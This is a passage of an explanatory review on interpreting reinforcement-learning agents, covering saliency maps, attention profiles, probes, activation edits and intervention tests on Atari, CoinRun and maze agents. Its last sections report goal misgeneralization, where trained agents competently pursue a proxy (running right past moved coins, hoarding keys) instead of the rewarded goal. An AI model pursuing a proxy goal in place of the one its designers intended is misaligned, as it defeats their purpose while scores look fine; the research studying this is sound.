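They first label the objects of interest in a set of images. In Breakout these are the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score display. Then they apply LRP in two passes. The first runs from the output back to the last hidden layer, which has 512 neurons in the Atari agents, and gives each neuron k a relevance R_k. They keep only the smallest group of neurons that accounts for 90% of the total. The second pass starts from each of these neurons separately, with a relevance of 1, and runs back to the image. For an object o, the profile is

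h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σ_k R_k(x) · R_k(o, x),

where x runs over the N images, k runs over the neurons that remain, and R_k(o, x) is the relevance to neuron k of all the pixels of object o, added together.

Here is an invented example with one image, two neurons and two objects.

| | Relevance to the output | Ball | Bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

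Neither neuron reaches 90% alone, so both stay in the calculation. The ball gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, and the bricks get 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40. Suppose that in a second image the same calculation gives 0.40 for the ball and 0.60 for the bricks. The average profile over both images is then 0.50 for each. An agent with an even split in each image would have the same profile, so the average doesn't show when an agent attends to something.

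Beylier and colleagues use this number as the first of five components in their method. They call this component quantification, and the other four are meant to guard against particular ways of being misled.

The researchers compare agents across conditions because saliency methods may favour large or sharp-edged objects. If LRP exaggerates the bricks, it should do so for every agent that sees the same images, so a difference between two agents needs another explanation. For behavioural grounding, they also change the game or give the agent a choice, to see whether its behaviour fits its profile. They use the same 50 images to track the profile during training, so any change must come from the network's weights and not from the frames the agent happened to reach. Finally, they repeat the main analyses with other saliency methods (gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation).

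The repetition is not fully independent, because SmoothGrad averages gradients, and Beylier and colleagues describe the gradient as a building block of LRP. Of the three checks, perturbation is the most independent.

### The bricks in Breakout

In the first case study, Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms (PPO, A2C, DQN and QR-DQN) on four Atari games. PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic) adjust the policy directly from recent experience. DQN and QR-DQN store past experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. QR-DQN is a version of DQN that predicts a distribution of possible returns for each action. All the agents' networks had the same design up to the output layer.

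Early in training, the Breakout profiles changed in much the same way for all four algorithms. Attention to the bricks and the score display fell, while attention to the ball and the paddle rose. Both changes came before the scores noticeably improved. During that period, a researcher with only the learning curve would have seen no noticeable progress, although the agent's network had already changed.

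The profiles then separated.

| Algorithm | Final score, about | Attention to bricks, about | Change in score with recoloured bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 400 | 20% | near 0 |
| PPO | 400 | 20% | near 0 |
| QR-DQN | 400 | 60% | towards −1 |
| DQN | 200 | 60% | towards −1 |

The last column comes from a test in which the researchers changed the colour of the bricks and nothing else. They calculated

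Δr = (r_changed − r_normal) / r_normal,

where each r is an average over ten episodes. A value of 0 means that the agent plays as well as before, and −1 means that it scores nothing. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels. None of the algorithms suffered measurably from that.

QR-DQN is the important case because it matched A2C and PPO in score but still collapsed when the bricks changed colour. DQN was fragile too, but its score was only half as high, so its fragility might reflect weaker play. QR-DQN's weakness was visible in its attention profile but not in its training score. The other three saliency methods also showed DQN and QR-DQN attending heavily to the bricks, though SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight in A2C and PPO than the other methods did.

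A defender of scores can rightly point out that the collapse is itself a score, and that a tester could have recoloured the bricks without computing saliency. In Breakout, the attention profile saves little work, because a tester could recolour each of the four labelled objects in turn. It is more useful when there are many candidates and each test takes a lot of time or computation. It also did not reveal this weakness in the first phase of training, when all four algorithms looked alike.

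Beylier and colleagues suspected that the replay buffer was partly responsible. A buffer lets an agent learn repeatedly from rare but informative events, which in Breakout may involve particular arrangements of bricks. They trained DQN and QR-DQN agents with buffers that held from 100 to 1,000,000 past steps. Attention to the bricks rose to about 60% with large buffers, compared with about 25% with small ones. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks, at a similar level of performance. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between algorithms, which differ in many ways at once, but they trained three agents per setting, and the effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

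DQN and QR-DQN may also attend to the bricks because they have to predict how much reward is still to come, and the remaining bricks directly affect that amount. Some of this attention could serve the prediction rather than the choice between left and right. The profile can't separate the two, because these networks use their predictions to make the choice.

The algorithms' profiles differed in every game, including Breakout. To test these differences, Beylier and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of agents' profiles and applied ANOSIM, which checks whether agents in the same group resemble each other more than they resemble agents in other groups. Its statistic R is 0 when the groups don't separate and 1 when they separate completely. R ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. The p-value was 0.01 in every game, the lowest possible with the test's 99 random reshufflings.

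### Two balls in Pong

Atari games don't let researchers change the reward without changing the visuals, so Beylier and colleagues wrote three variants of their own Pong game for A2C agents.

| Variant | Ball 1 | Ball 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +1 for a point, −1 for a miss | absent |
| Distractor | +1 for a point, −1 for a miss | no reward |
| Dual | +1 for a point, −1 for a miss | +1 for each hit, −1 for a miss |

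In each variant, attention went first to the displayed scores, then to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle and last to the agent's own paddle. Attention to the agent's own paddle rose at the same time as performance rather than before it, so the early signal from Breakout is not a general rule.

At the end of training, agents from the distractor variant gave more attention to ball 1, and agents from the dual variant gave more to ball 2. ANOSIM separated the two groups of 50 agents almost perfectly (R = 0.97, p = 0.01). However, the distractor agents still gave ball 2 a noticeable share of their attention, so they had not learned to disregard it.

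The researchers then made 20 agents from each variant choose between the two balls. In each of 100 trials, both balls arrived at the agent's side at the same moment, too far apart for the paddle to reach both. The agents most often went for the ball that had the larger share of their attention, and the distractor agents sometimes went for ball 2, which had never earned them any reward.

The reward alone would lead us to expect distractor agents to prefer ball 1, so we hardly need saliency to predict that. Their leftover interest in a worthless ball is the more interesting result because it is harder to guess from the reward. It appeared in both the attention profile and the agents' choices, but an ordinary training score wouldn't identify it as the reason for a lost point.

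The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the reward. Ball 2 bounces off both paddles in the distractor variant but passes through the opponent's paddle in the dual variant. The two groups of agents therefore learned in games with different physics as well as different rewards, and either difference could have affected their attention.

The colour swap, which Beylier and colleagues used to check that agents were not just reacting to the look of a ball, has a similar problem. They exchanged the colours of the two balls, trained 20 new agents for each variant, and found the same pattern of attention as before. They conclude that the agents' choices reflected what they had learned about each ball. But the agents saw the game in greyscale, so the swap changed the image very little. Ball 1 was light grey, with a brightness of 236 out of 255, and ball 2 was yellow, which the usual conversion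 turns into a grey of about 226. The new agents could also have learned the new colours during training. To find out whether an agent uses colour, one would have to swap the balls' colours after training it and see which ball it chooses.

Beylier and colleagues programmed the opponent's paddle to follow the height of ball 1. Even if the two balls looked nearly the same, an agent could therefore identify the one that matters by checking which was level with the opponent's paddle. The attention profiles show that the agents attended to this paddle, but not whether they used it in this way.

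### What the labels leave out

Beylier and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit. A label can mark a ball or a paddle, but not the distance between them or how fast they approach each other, and playing Pong depends on these relations. An agent that compares the heights of the ball and paddle may have the same attention profile as one that responds to each separately.

Attention profiles are also hard to interpret because objects differ in size. The later version of the measure adds up the relevance of an object's pixels, whereas the 2024 version averaged it over the pixels that had any, so a wall of bricks can now have a large total made up of many small values. This doesn't affect comparisons between agents on the same images, but it makes it risky to say that an agent attends more to the bricks than to the ball. In experiments with larger balls, Beylier and colleagues could not fully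 separate the method's response to size from real changes in strategy.

Each frame used for an attention profile must contain all the labelled objects with no overlap between them, which excludes any moment when the ball covers part of a brick or a paddle. Beylier and colleagues read the positions of moving objects in Atari games from the console's memory, and their other environments could label every object automatically. A camera on a real robot provides neither source of labels. For such cases they suggest automatic segmentation tools, and they tested the effect of labelling errors in a task where an arm parks a remote-controlled car. Losing one label disturbed the profile most when there were a few large objects, but with many small parts the profile was more sensitive to swapped labels.

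The more basic problem is that a researcher must choose which objects to label. A raw saliency map covers every pixel, which was its advantage over a score test, but a profile separates out only the labelled objects and counts the rest of the image as background. In custom Pong, the three methods other than LRP each placed more than 60% of the saliency on the background. If someone had profiled the Sonic agent with labels for the character, the enemies and the platforms, the timer would have been counted as background too.

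## The view that only interventions show which cue an agent uses

Claiming that the Sonic agent uses the timer means predicting that it would act differently if the timer showed something else. A high score doesn't test that prediction, and neither does a bright patch over the timer on a heat map. On the strictest of the three views, scores and maps can only suggest an experiment, and someone then has to change the timer, hold everything else fixed and watch what the agent does.

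Perturbation saliency alters the image, as this view demands, but it measures a shift in the network's raw action scores on a single frame, and those can shift without changing the action. Smudging also removes the ball instead of moving it, so the map doesn't show whether the agent would follow the ball to a new place.

### Forty-six claims about agents

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed how researchers used saliency maps of agents. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used the maps as evidence about behaviour, and collected 46 claims from them. In all 46, the researchers interpreted the bright areas as the agent's focus. In 40 (87%), they also proposed what the agent had learned.

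Only three of the 46 claims (7%) came with any further evidence. One of the three relied on more saliency maps from further runs of the game. For the other two, researchers had changed the image to see how the agent responded.

Some of the claims were hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it's unclear what behaviour would disprove this. The sample is small and dates from 2019 or earlier, so the share may have changed, but the practice continues. In a student project, *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) compared heat maps of five CoinRun agents and inferred "weak spatial grounding" from one agent's scattered maps, without changing anything in the game.

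### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim so that a test could prove it false. The claim should say that certain objects are salient because the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. The researcher then changes those objects and checks whether the prediction holds. Atrey and colleagues did this with ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object and the value of every counter. The game draws each image from the altered state, so the image follows the game's rules.

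"Exploratory Not Explanatory" tests three claims on agents trained with A2C. The first concerns Breakout, where agents are famous for digging a tunnel through the bricks. Saliency is high around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent aims at it. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the area of high saliency should move with the bricks when they are all shifted sideways. Instead, the saliency faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern.

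The brightness therefore depended on where the tunnel was. However, Atrey and colleagues measured saliency in this test, not where the agent sent the ball. Their result shows that the map is not evidence of aiming, but the agent may still aim at tunnels in some positions.

The next test was closer to what the strict view requires. In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character. Since the game is deterministic, the agent might have used the score to tell where it was on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at the same intervals, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000.

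All four changes affected the reward over the first 1,000 steps, usually because the agent died early. The size of the effect varied, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Across the four conditions, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The agent did depend on the score, so the map correctly highlighted it, but the brightness gave almost no indication of how much harm a particular change would do.

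In the last test, enemies appeared to be more salient when they were near the player, as if the agent had learned to watch for close ones. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation between distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, but their table shows statistically clear correlations for two of the five enemies, one negative (−0.275) and one positive (0.119). When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, no correlation was larger than 0.063 in size. Distance alone therefore doesn't explain the correlations for those two enemies in ordinary play.

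Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but not for confirming them. They tested one type of agent on two games, and only the Amidar score test measured the effect on play.

### Maps of networks with random weights

An intervention can also test a saliency method. If a saliency map describes what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another from output to input, and redrew the maps at each step.

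Gradient maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. But maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same no matter how many layers they randomised. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces a picture very similar to the guided backpropagation maps.

Other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's brightness. In its maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. Only the signs of the values lost their relation to the original map, a change that a viewer could easily miss. This matters for LRP, the method behind the attention profiles, because one common version is equivalent to gradient times brightness in certain simple networks. Lapuschkin and colleagues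 used a different version for their Atari agents, so the result doesn't automatically apply to their maps.

The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had determined the answer.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images could explain these failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A faithful map of a trained network should highlight it, and a map of a random network may highlight it too, because even random weights preserve much of an image's structure. The two maps can then match even if the method is sound.

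To separate these explanations, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, each to 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps differed from that of a random network. Guided backpropagation did equally well on pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only one photograph determined the answer. It passed the check on these tasks, as the plain gradient did. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the check may be too weak to tell good methods from bad ones.

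The change in a map can also be misleading. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network's output less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) treats a failed check as applying only to the combination of method, network and task that was tested. Researchers still use the check, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). The comparison with an untrained network is still worth making for agents, as the human-gaze study showed. But a method can pass and still highlight cues that the agent doesn't rely on, because the check only tests whether the map depends on the weights.

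### What a probe can read

Instead of mapping influence on the image, a researcher can look for the cue inside the network. Let h be the list of activations in one layer. A linear probe predicts the cue c, for example the ball's horizontal position, as

ĉ = w · h + b,

where the researcher fits the weights w and the constant b on labelled frames and then checks the predictions on new ones. The agent's own weights stay as they are. If the predictions are accurate, the cue varies along the direction w in the network's activations.

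The rest of the network may still ignore that direction. Suppose that the network computes its raw score for "left" as u · h. If we push the activations by an amount α along w, the score becomes

u · (h + αw) = u · h + α(u · w).

When u and w are at right angles, u · w is zero, so no push affects the score. For example, suppose the first of two activations carries the ball's colour and the second carries its position, with w = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1). The probe then reads the colour perfectly, but the action doesn't depend on the colour.

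The same gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses appears in language models. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a probe was highly accurate, but pushing the activations in the probe's direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

To test whether an agent uses a piece of information, researchers therefore edit its activations and watch its behaviour. They can remove the information (ablation), overwrite it with a chosen value, or replace the activations with ones recorded in a different situation.

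### Blinding a CoinRun agent

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues used ablation on an agent that failed only about one in 200 levels of CoinRun. Besides choosing actions, its network estimated the chance of reaching the coin. The researchers divided this estimate among the activations of a hidden layer, then grouped the results into a few recurring patterns. Several patterns corresponded to coins, enemies moving left, and the rotating saws that kill the character on contact.

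The patterns were informative but imprecise detectors. In one frame, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the network's coin pattern responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to be next to a wall. Hilton and colleagues think the network identifies objects by small arrangements of pixels, since playing the game doesn't require much more visual ability than that.

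They also noticed a difficulty with redundant cues. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. A map of influence would look different in each case, but the estimate would be the same whenever the coin and wall appear together.

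To find out whether the agent used the patterns, Hilton and colleagues edited its weights to remove one of them. If v is the direction of the pattern and a is the list of activations, the edit replaces a with

a′ = a − (a · v / ‖v‖²) v,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (2, 1), for example, a · v is 2 and the length of v is 1, so a′ is (0.8, −0.6). Nothing of the pattern remains in a′, because a′ · v is zero. The researchers then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what had caused the failures.

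| Version | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw pattern removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible saws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the saw pattern increased deaths by saw more than 30-fold, while other failures stayed about the same. This is strong evidence that the agent used the pattern to avoid saws. The enemy edit was less selective, because collisions with right-moving enemies rose about eightfold, though an enemy can change direction after the agent has failed to notice it.

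The edit was incomplete, as the last row shows. When the researchers made the saws invisible in the game, the original agent died on them in 32% of levels, so the edited agent was still avoiding many saws. It must have had other ways of detecting them. Repeating the edit increased the blindness to at most about 50% before the agent's other abilities began to suffer.

### Varied levels and readable features

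Hilton and colleagues found such patterns only in agents that had trained on many different levels. Their "diversity hypothesis" is that features people can interpret tend to arise if, and only if, the training environment varies enough in the relevant respect. CoinRun varies the layout of objects, and the interpretable features were about objects. It has only a few visual textures, and the features in the earliest layers seemed to be memorised arrangements of colour.

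To test the idea, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged whether each of eight features per agent responded consistently to the same objects and whether its influence on the estimate made sense. The table gives averages over the two agents, and the feature judgments are also averaged over the two researchers.

| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved | Features judged interpretable |
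|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% |

Interpretability and success on new levels rose together, while the training score barely changed. With 100 training levels, the agent's estimate climbed smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained. Its features also responded to irrelevant background objects.

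The judgements were rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one judge gave 52.5% and the other 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped when the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is right, shortcuts will be hard to find this way, because an agent that trained on little variety is the most likely to have learned one and the hardest to interpret.

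### Moving the cheese inside the network

Ablation shows what an agent can't do without a piece of information. Inserting false information and seeing the agent act on it is more impressive. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using an agent that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

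The agent's choice of path is partly predictable. Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path leads to the cheese and the other to the corner. They could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, using three distances that included how far the cheese is from the fork. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese is right 71.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to reach cheese that was near the fork.

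About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels out of 128 whose activations followed the cheese around the maze. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 200 mazes, the researchers replaced the activations of these 11 channels with activations recorded in another maze. The agent's most probable action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected the choice mainly through the position of the cheese, though they also carried other information.

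The researchers then set a single activation, out of 32,768 in that layer, to +5.5. The agent often ignored the real cheese and walked towards the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation. To measure how readily the agent went to a chosen square in 13-by-13 mazes, they averaged its probability of taking each step along the direct path. The average over all squares was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

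A map of the channels could not have shown that some edits would have an effect in only one direction. Subtracting the difference between the activations with and without cheese made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to do so.

Moving the cheese in the game is a simpler way to test whether the agent relies on it than editing the network, and in this study it was also more effective. The internal edits show where the cheese information is and which part of it affects the action. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* traced this information further through the same network and found channels in the last convolutional layer that signal a direction to move. These often point towards the top right when the cheese is somewhere else. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025)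 has since looked inside agents for the puzzle game Sokoban, and *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* has done the same for a game with several keys to collect. The latter names replication in other environments and networks as the most important next step.

### Features that take up most of the activity

Researchers in this area often look for whatever accounts for most of a network's activity and assume that it matters most. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this assumption in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using networks whose task they had designed. Each network received 32 binary inputs and reported two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd.

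The networks learned to report both features perfectly on new data, so both mattered equally to the output. Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature could explain. *Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained more than 50% and the hard one about 5%.

For example, a network could have two activations, one that is +5 or −5 depending on an object's colour and one that is +1 or −1 depending on its shape. Colour then accounts for 25/26 of the variance in the activations, or 96%. The network can still output both colour and shape perfectly, because the sign of each activation is enough to determine them.

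Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. Networks learn easy features first, and the features learned first take up more of the variation. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The rest seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in many ways, which spreads its traces over more dimensions. Rare features also took up less variation than common ones of the same difficulty, although the networks output both without error.

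The feature that image networks represented most strongly depended on their design. Plain convolutional networks favoured colour, while networks with shortcut connections between layers favoured shape, even though colour was the easier feature for both. These networks learned from labelled data rather than reward, so the effect sizes may differ in agents. Still, a researcher who found mostly colour in an agent's activations couldn't conclude that the agent relied on colour more than on shape.

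Editing activations has the same problem. Lampinen and colleagues showed that pushing the activations in the right direction could flip the network's answer on either feature without changing its answer on the other, but the hard feature needed a much smaller push. In the two-activation example, a push of 2 can reverse the shape answer, while the colour answer needs more than 5. If we used a push of 2 for both, we would wrongly conclude that the network relied only on shape.

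### When the altered input is unfamiliar

Suppose a researcher covers the ball with a black square and the agent's score collapses. The agent may have relied on the ball, or the square, which appeared in no training image, may have disrupted the network's calculations in general. In the second case, the failure shows that the agent is fragile, not that it relied on the ball. The same doubt applies to the recoloured bricks in Breakout, since QR-DQN may have failed without ever having used brick colour.

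Atrey and colleagues make this objection to saliency methods that blur or mask pixels, and they change the state of the game instead. This ensures that the game can produce the resulting image, but not that the agent is familiar with it. For example, the game can display an Amidar score that starts at 3,000 and decreases, but the agent is unlikely to have seen one during training.

A control, such as the recoloured score display and wall in the Breakout test, can help rule out a general breakdown. Mini and colleagues used a similar control when they swapped in activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place. In the test with invisible saws, the pattern of failures was evidence against a general breakdown, which should also have caused more collisions with enemies. Only deaths by saw increased.

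The direction of the change is even better evidence. If the agent were merely fragile, we would expect it to play worse, but we couldn't predict where it would go. If the cheese moves to the left and the agent follows it, general confusion is a poor explanation. Moving a cue and predicting the agent's new action is therefore more convincing than removing the cue and recording a lower score.

### Side effects and backup routes

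An edit may also change more than the researcher intended. In the CoinRun agent, the pattern that responded to coins also responded to a small square in the corner of the screen that shows the character's speed. Removing the pattern would also remove some information about speed, so any loss of skill might have nothing to do with coins. Changes to the game carry the same risk. If we move the player's character in Amidar to test the agent's response to one enemy, we also change the character's distance from all the others. Atrey and colleagues call such interventions "fat-hand".

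Researchers can check an intervention for side effects by measuring abilities that it should not have changed, as Hilton and colleagues did when they counted each cause of failure separately. These controls can reveal a side effect only if researchers measured the ability that was impaired.

Edits that have no effect are harder to interpret. The saw edit produced only about 39% of the extra deaths that invisible saws did. If the agent's other ways of detecting saws had been slightly better, the edit might have changed nothing, and a researcher could have concluded that the agent didn't rely on saws. Changing the game removes the cue from every route through the network, so it is usually a better way to find out whether an agent relies on a cue than editing the network.

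### Matching the claim to the evidence

By 2026, most interpretability researchers accepted that correlations are not enough, but they still disagreed about how much an intervention proves. Joshi and colleagues sort claims about language models into three levels. If activations predict that a model will refuse a request, that shows only that refusal can be read from them. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the tested conditions. A claim about what the model would have done in one past case, had its activations been different, needs even stronger evidence.

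They find that researchers often describe evidence from one level in the language of a higher one. For example, researchers may remove a group of components, see a behaviour disappear, and claim to have found *the* mechanism for it. Backup routes like those in the CoinRun agent are one reason to doubt such a claim.

As a practical standard, Lampinen and colleagues count a pattern of activity as a representation of a cue if researchers can reliably read the cue from it and if changing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. Some researchers would rather stop trying to explain internals and work towards measurable goals. Joshi and colleagues reply that we'd still need causal reasoning to know when success on such a goal should carry over to new conditions.

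Interventions are easier to run on game agents than on language models, because a researcher can restore the same moment of play and run it again with only one cue changed. The results still depend on which moments the researcher chooses. The maze agent tended to go for cheese close to the fork and pass by cheese far away. A researcher who tested only small mazes could therefore conclude that the network relies strongly on the cheese, even though it often ignores the cheese in large mazes.

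## Do agents with equal scores use the same cues?

Agents with equal training scores can use different cues, as the earlier argument about returns shows, but whether they do has to be tested. If they always used the same cues, researchers would have little need for attention profiles or interventions. To test this, researchers take agents that do well in training, change the task so that two cues no longer agree, and see which cue the agents follow.

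### A coin in the wrong place

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the moved-coin test mentioned earlier. They used PPO to train agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels where the coin was in its usual place next to the end wall, then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

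This failure is called goal misgeneralization. Under new conditions, the agent still acts competently but earns little reward because it seems to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. Shah, Varma and colleagues introduced the term in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and repeated the CoinRun experiment with the same result.

In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about repairing this failure, the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A policy that ignores the screen and picks at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava, so its score may not reflect even partial success at learning to go to the coin.

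Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agents ran into the visible coin more often than that, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents ran past it far less often, and higher percentages helped more. Yet the training score would barely differ between an agent that looks for the coin and one that doesn't. If an agent ignored the coin and still hit it in 55% of the changed levels, it would miss the coin in only 0.9% of all levels (45% of the 2%). But in 100,000 training levels, that is 900 levels where running to the right earns nothing, which seems to be enough to change what the agent learns.

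The moved coins can be close to the usual place. Shah and colleagues put the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level, and the agent could then cope with coins anywhere. Agents needed more variety in mazes, where Langosco and colleagues trained them to find cheese in a region at the top right. Those agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

### The wall and the coin

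Even within one agent, two outputs can depend on different cues. A PPO agent chooses actions and also estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates across 950 CoinRun images. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. Gradient maps of the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

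The agent's estimate was highest just before the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Its actions seem to follow the simpler rule "move right" rather than "run to the wall". A saliency map of the estimate would therefore have highlighted the wrong cue for the actions.

Evidence from inside the network can mislead in the same way. Hilton and colleagues found a coin pattern in an agent that runs past moved coins unless it happens to bump into them.

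### The wrong goal or no goal

A low score on a changed task doesn't tell us whether the agent is heading for the wrong place or is simply lost. To make this distinction exact, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path, written τ. In the first, the path comes from an agent that pursues some reward R. In the second, it comes from a "device" d, a fixed rule that turns observations into actions without any goal. The probabilities of the path are

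p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) η(d),

where η is the prior weight of each reward or rule. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward is low and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average.

The researchers compared two explanations, a goal-directed agent and a device, for artificial paths in a 20 by 20 grid. Some paths led reliably to where the goal had been in training, not to where it was now. Their negative log probability was 14.1 for an agent and 30 for a device, which favours the agent by a factor of about e¹⁶, or several million. Other paths wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point. Their values were 72 for an agent and 69 for a device, which favours the device. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers had to judge from the agent's behaviour.

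Another of their experiments shows that agents can learn to follow a misleading cue even if it doesn't match the reward perfectly in training. Agents had to collect keys to open chests, and were rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Some spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

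Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in each experiment was consistent across several random seeds. CoinRun agents with equal scores may therefore have used the same cue, though the wrong one. Even if they did, their scores wouldn't show which cue it was.

### One hundred agents in a small maze

In other tasks, agents that differ only in their random seeds do use different cues. The evidence comes from a follow-up to a second maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. In the original experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggested that it relied more on colour than on shape.

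Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a flaw in this test. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 large mazes, this erased the gem about 20% of the time and the line about half the time, so the agent often had no visible line to choose. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow.

They therefore built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares, with objects that stay visible and have pure colours. The maze has no dead ends, so an agent never has to cross one object to reach the other. Training an agent takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to train many.

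In one experiment, 100 agents learned to find a yellow line. They differed only in their random seed, and each was tested on the same 1,000 new mazes. A trained agent takes about 4 steps to reach its goal, compared with 96 for an agent that moves at random. Preference was measured by which of two objects an agent reached first. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object first about 20% of the time, so reaching one object first 80% of the time counted as a full preference.

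Given a red line and a yellow gem, most agents were still competent and strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. Several were equally competent but had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred it and others preferred the gem. When the line was blue, some agents had trouble finding either object.

### Yellow is red plus green

Ramanauskas and Şimşek use the way computers store images to explain why agents rely on shape when the line is green but on colour when it's red. An image consists of three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the highest value in the red and green channels and zero in the blue one. On a black background, an agent can therefore find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and all three work equally well in training.

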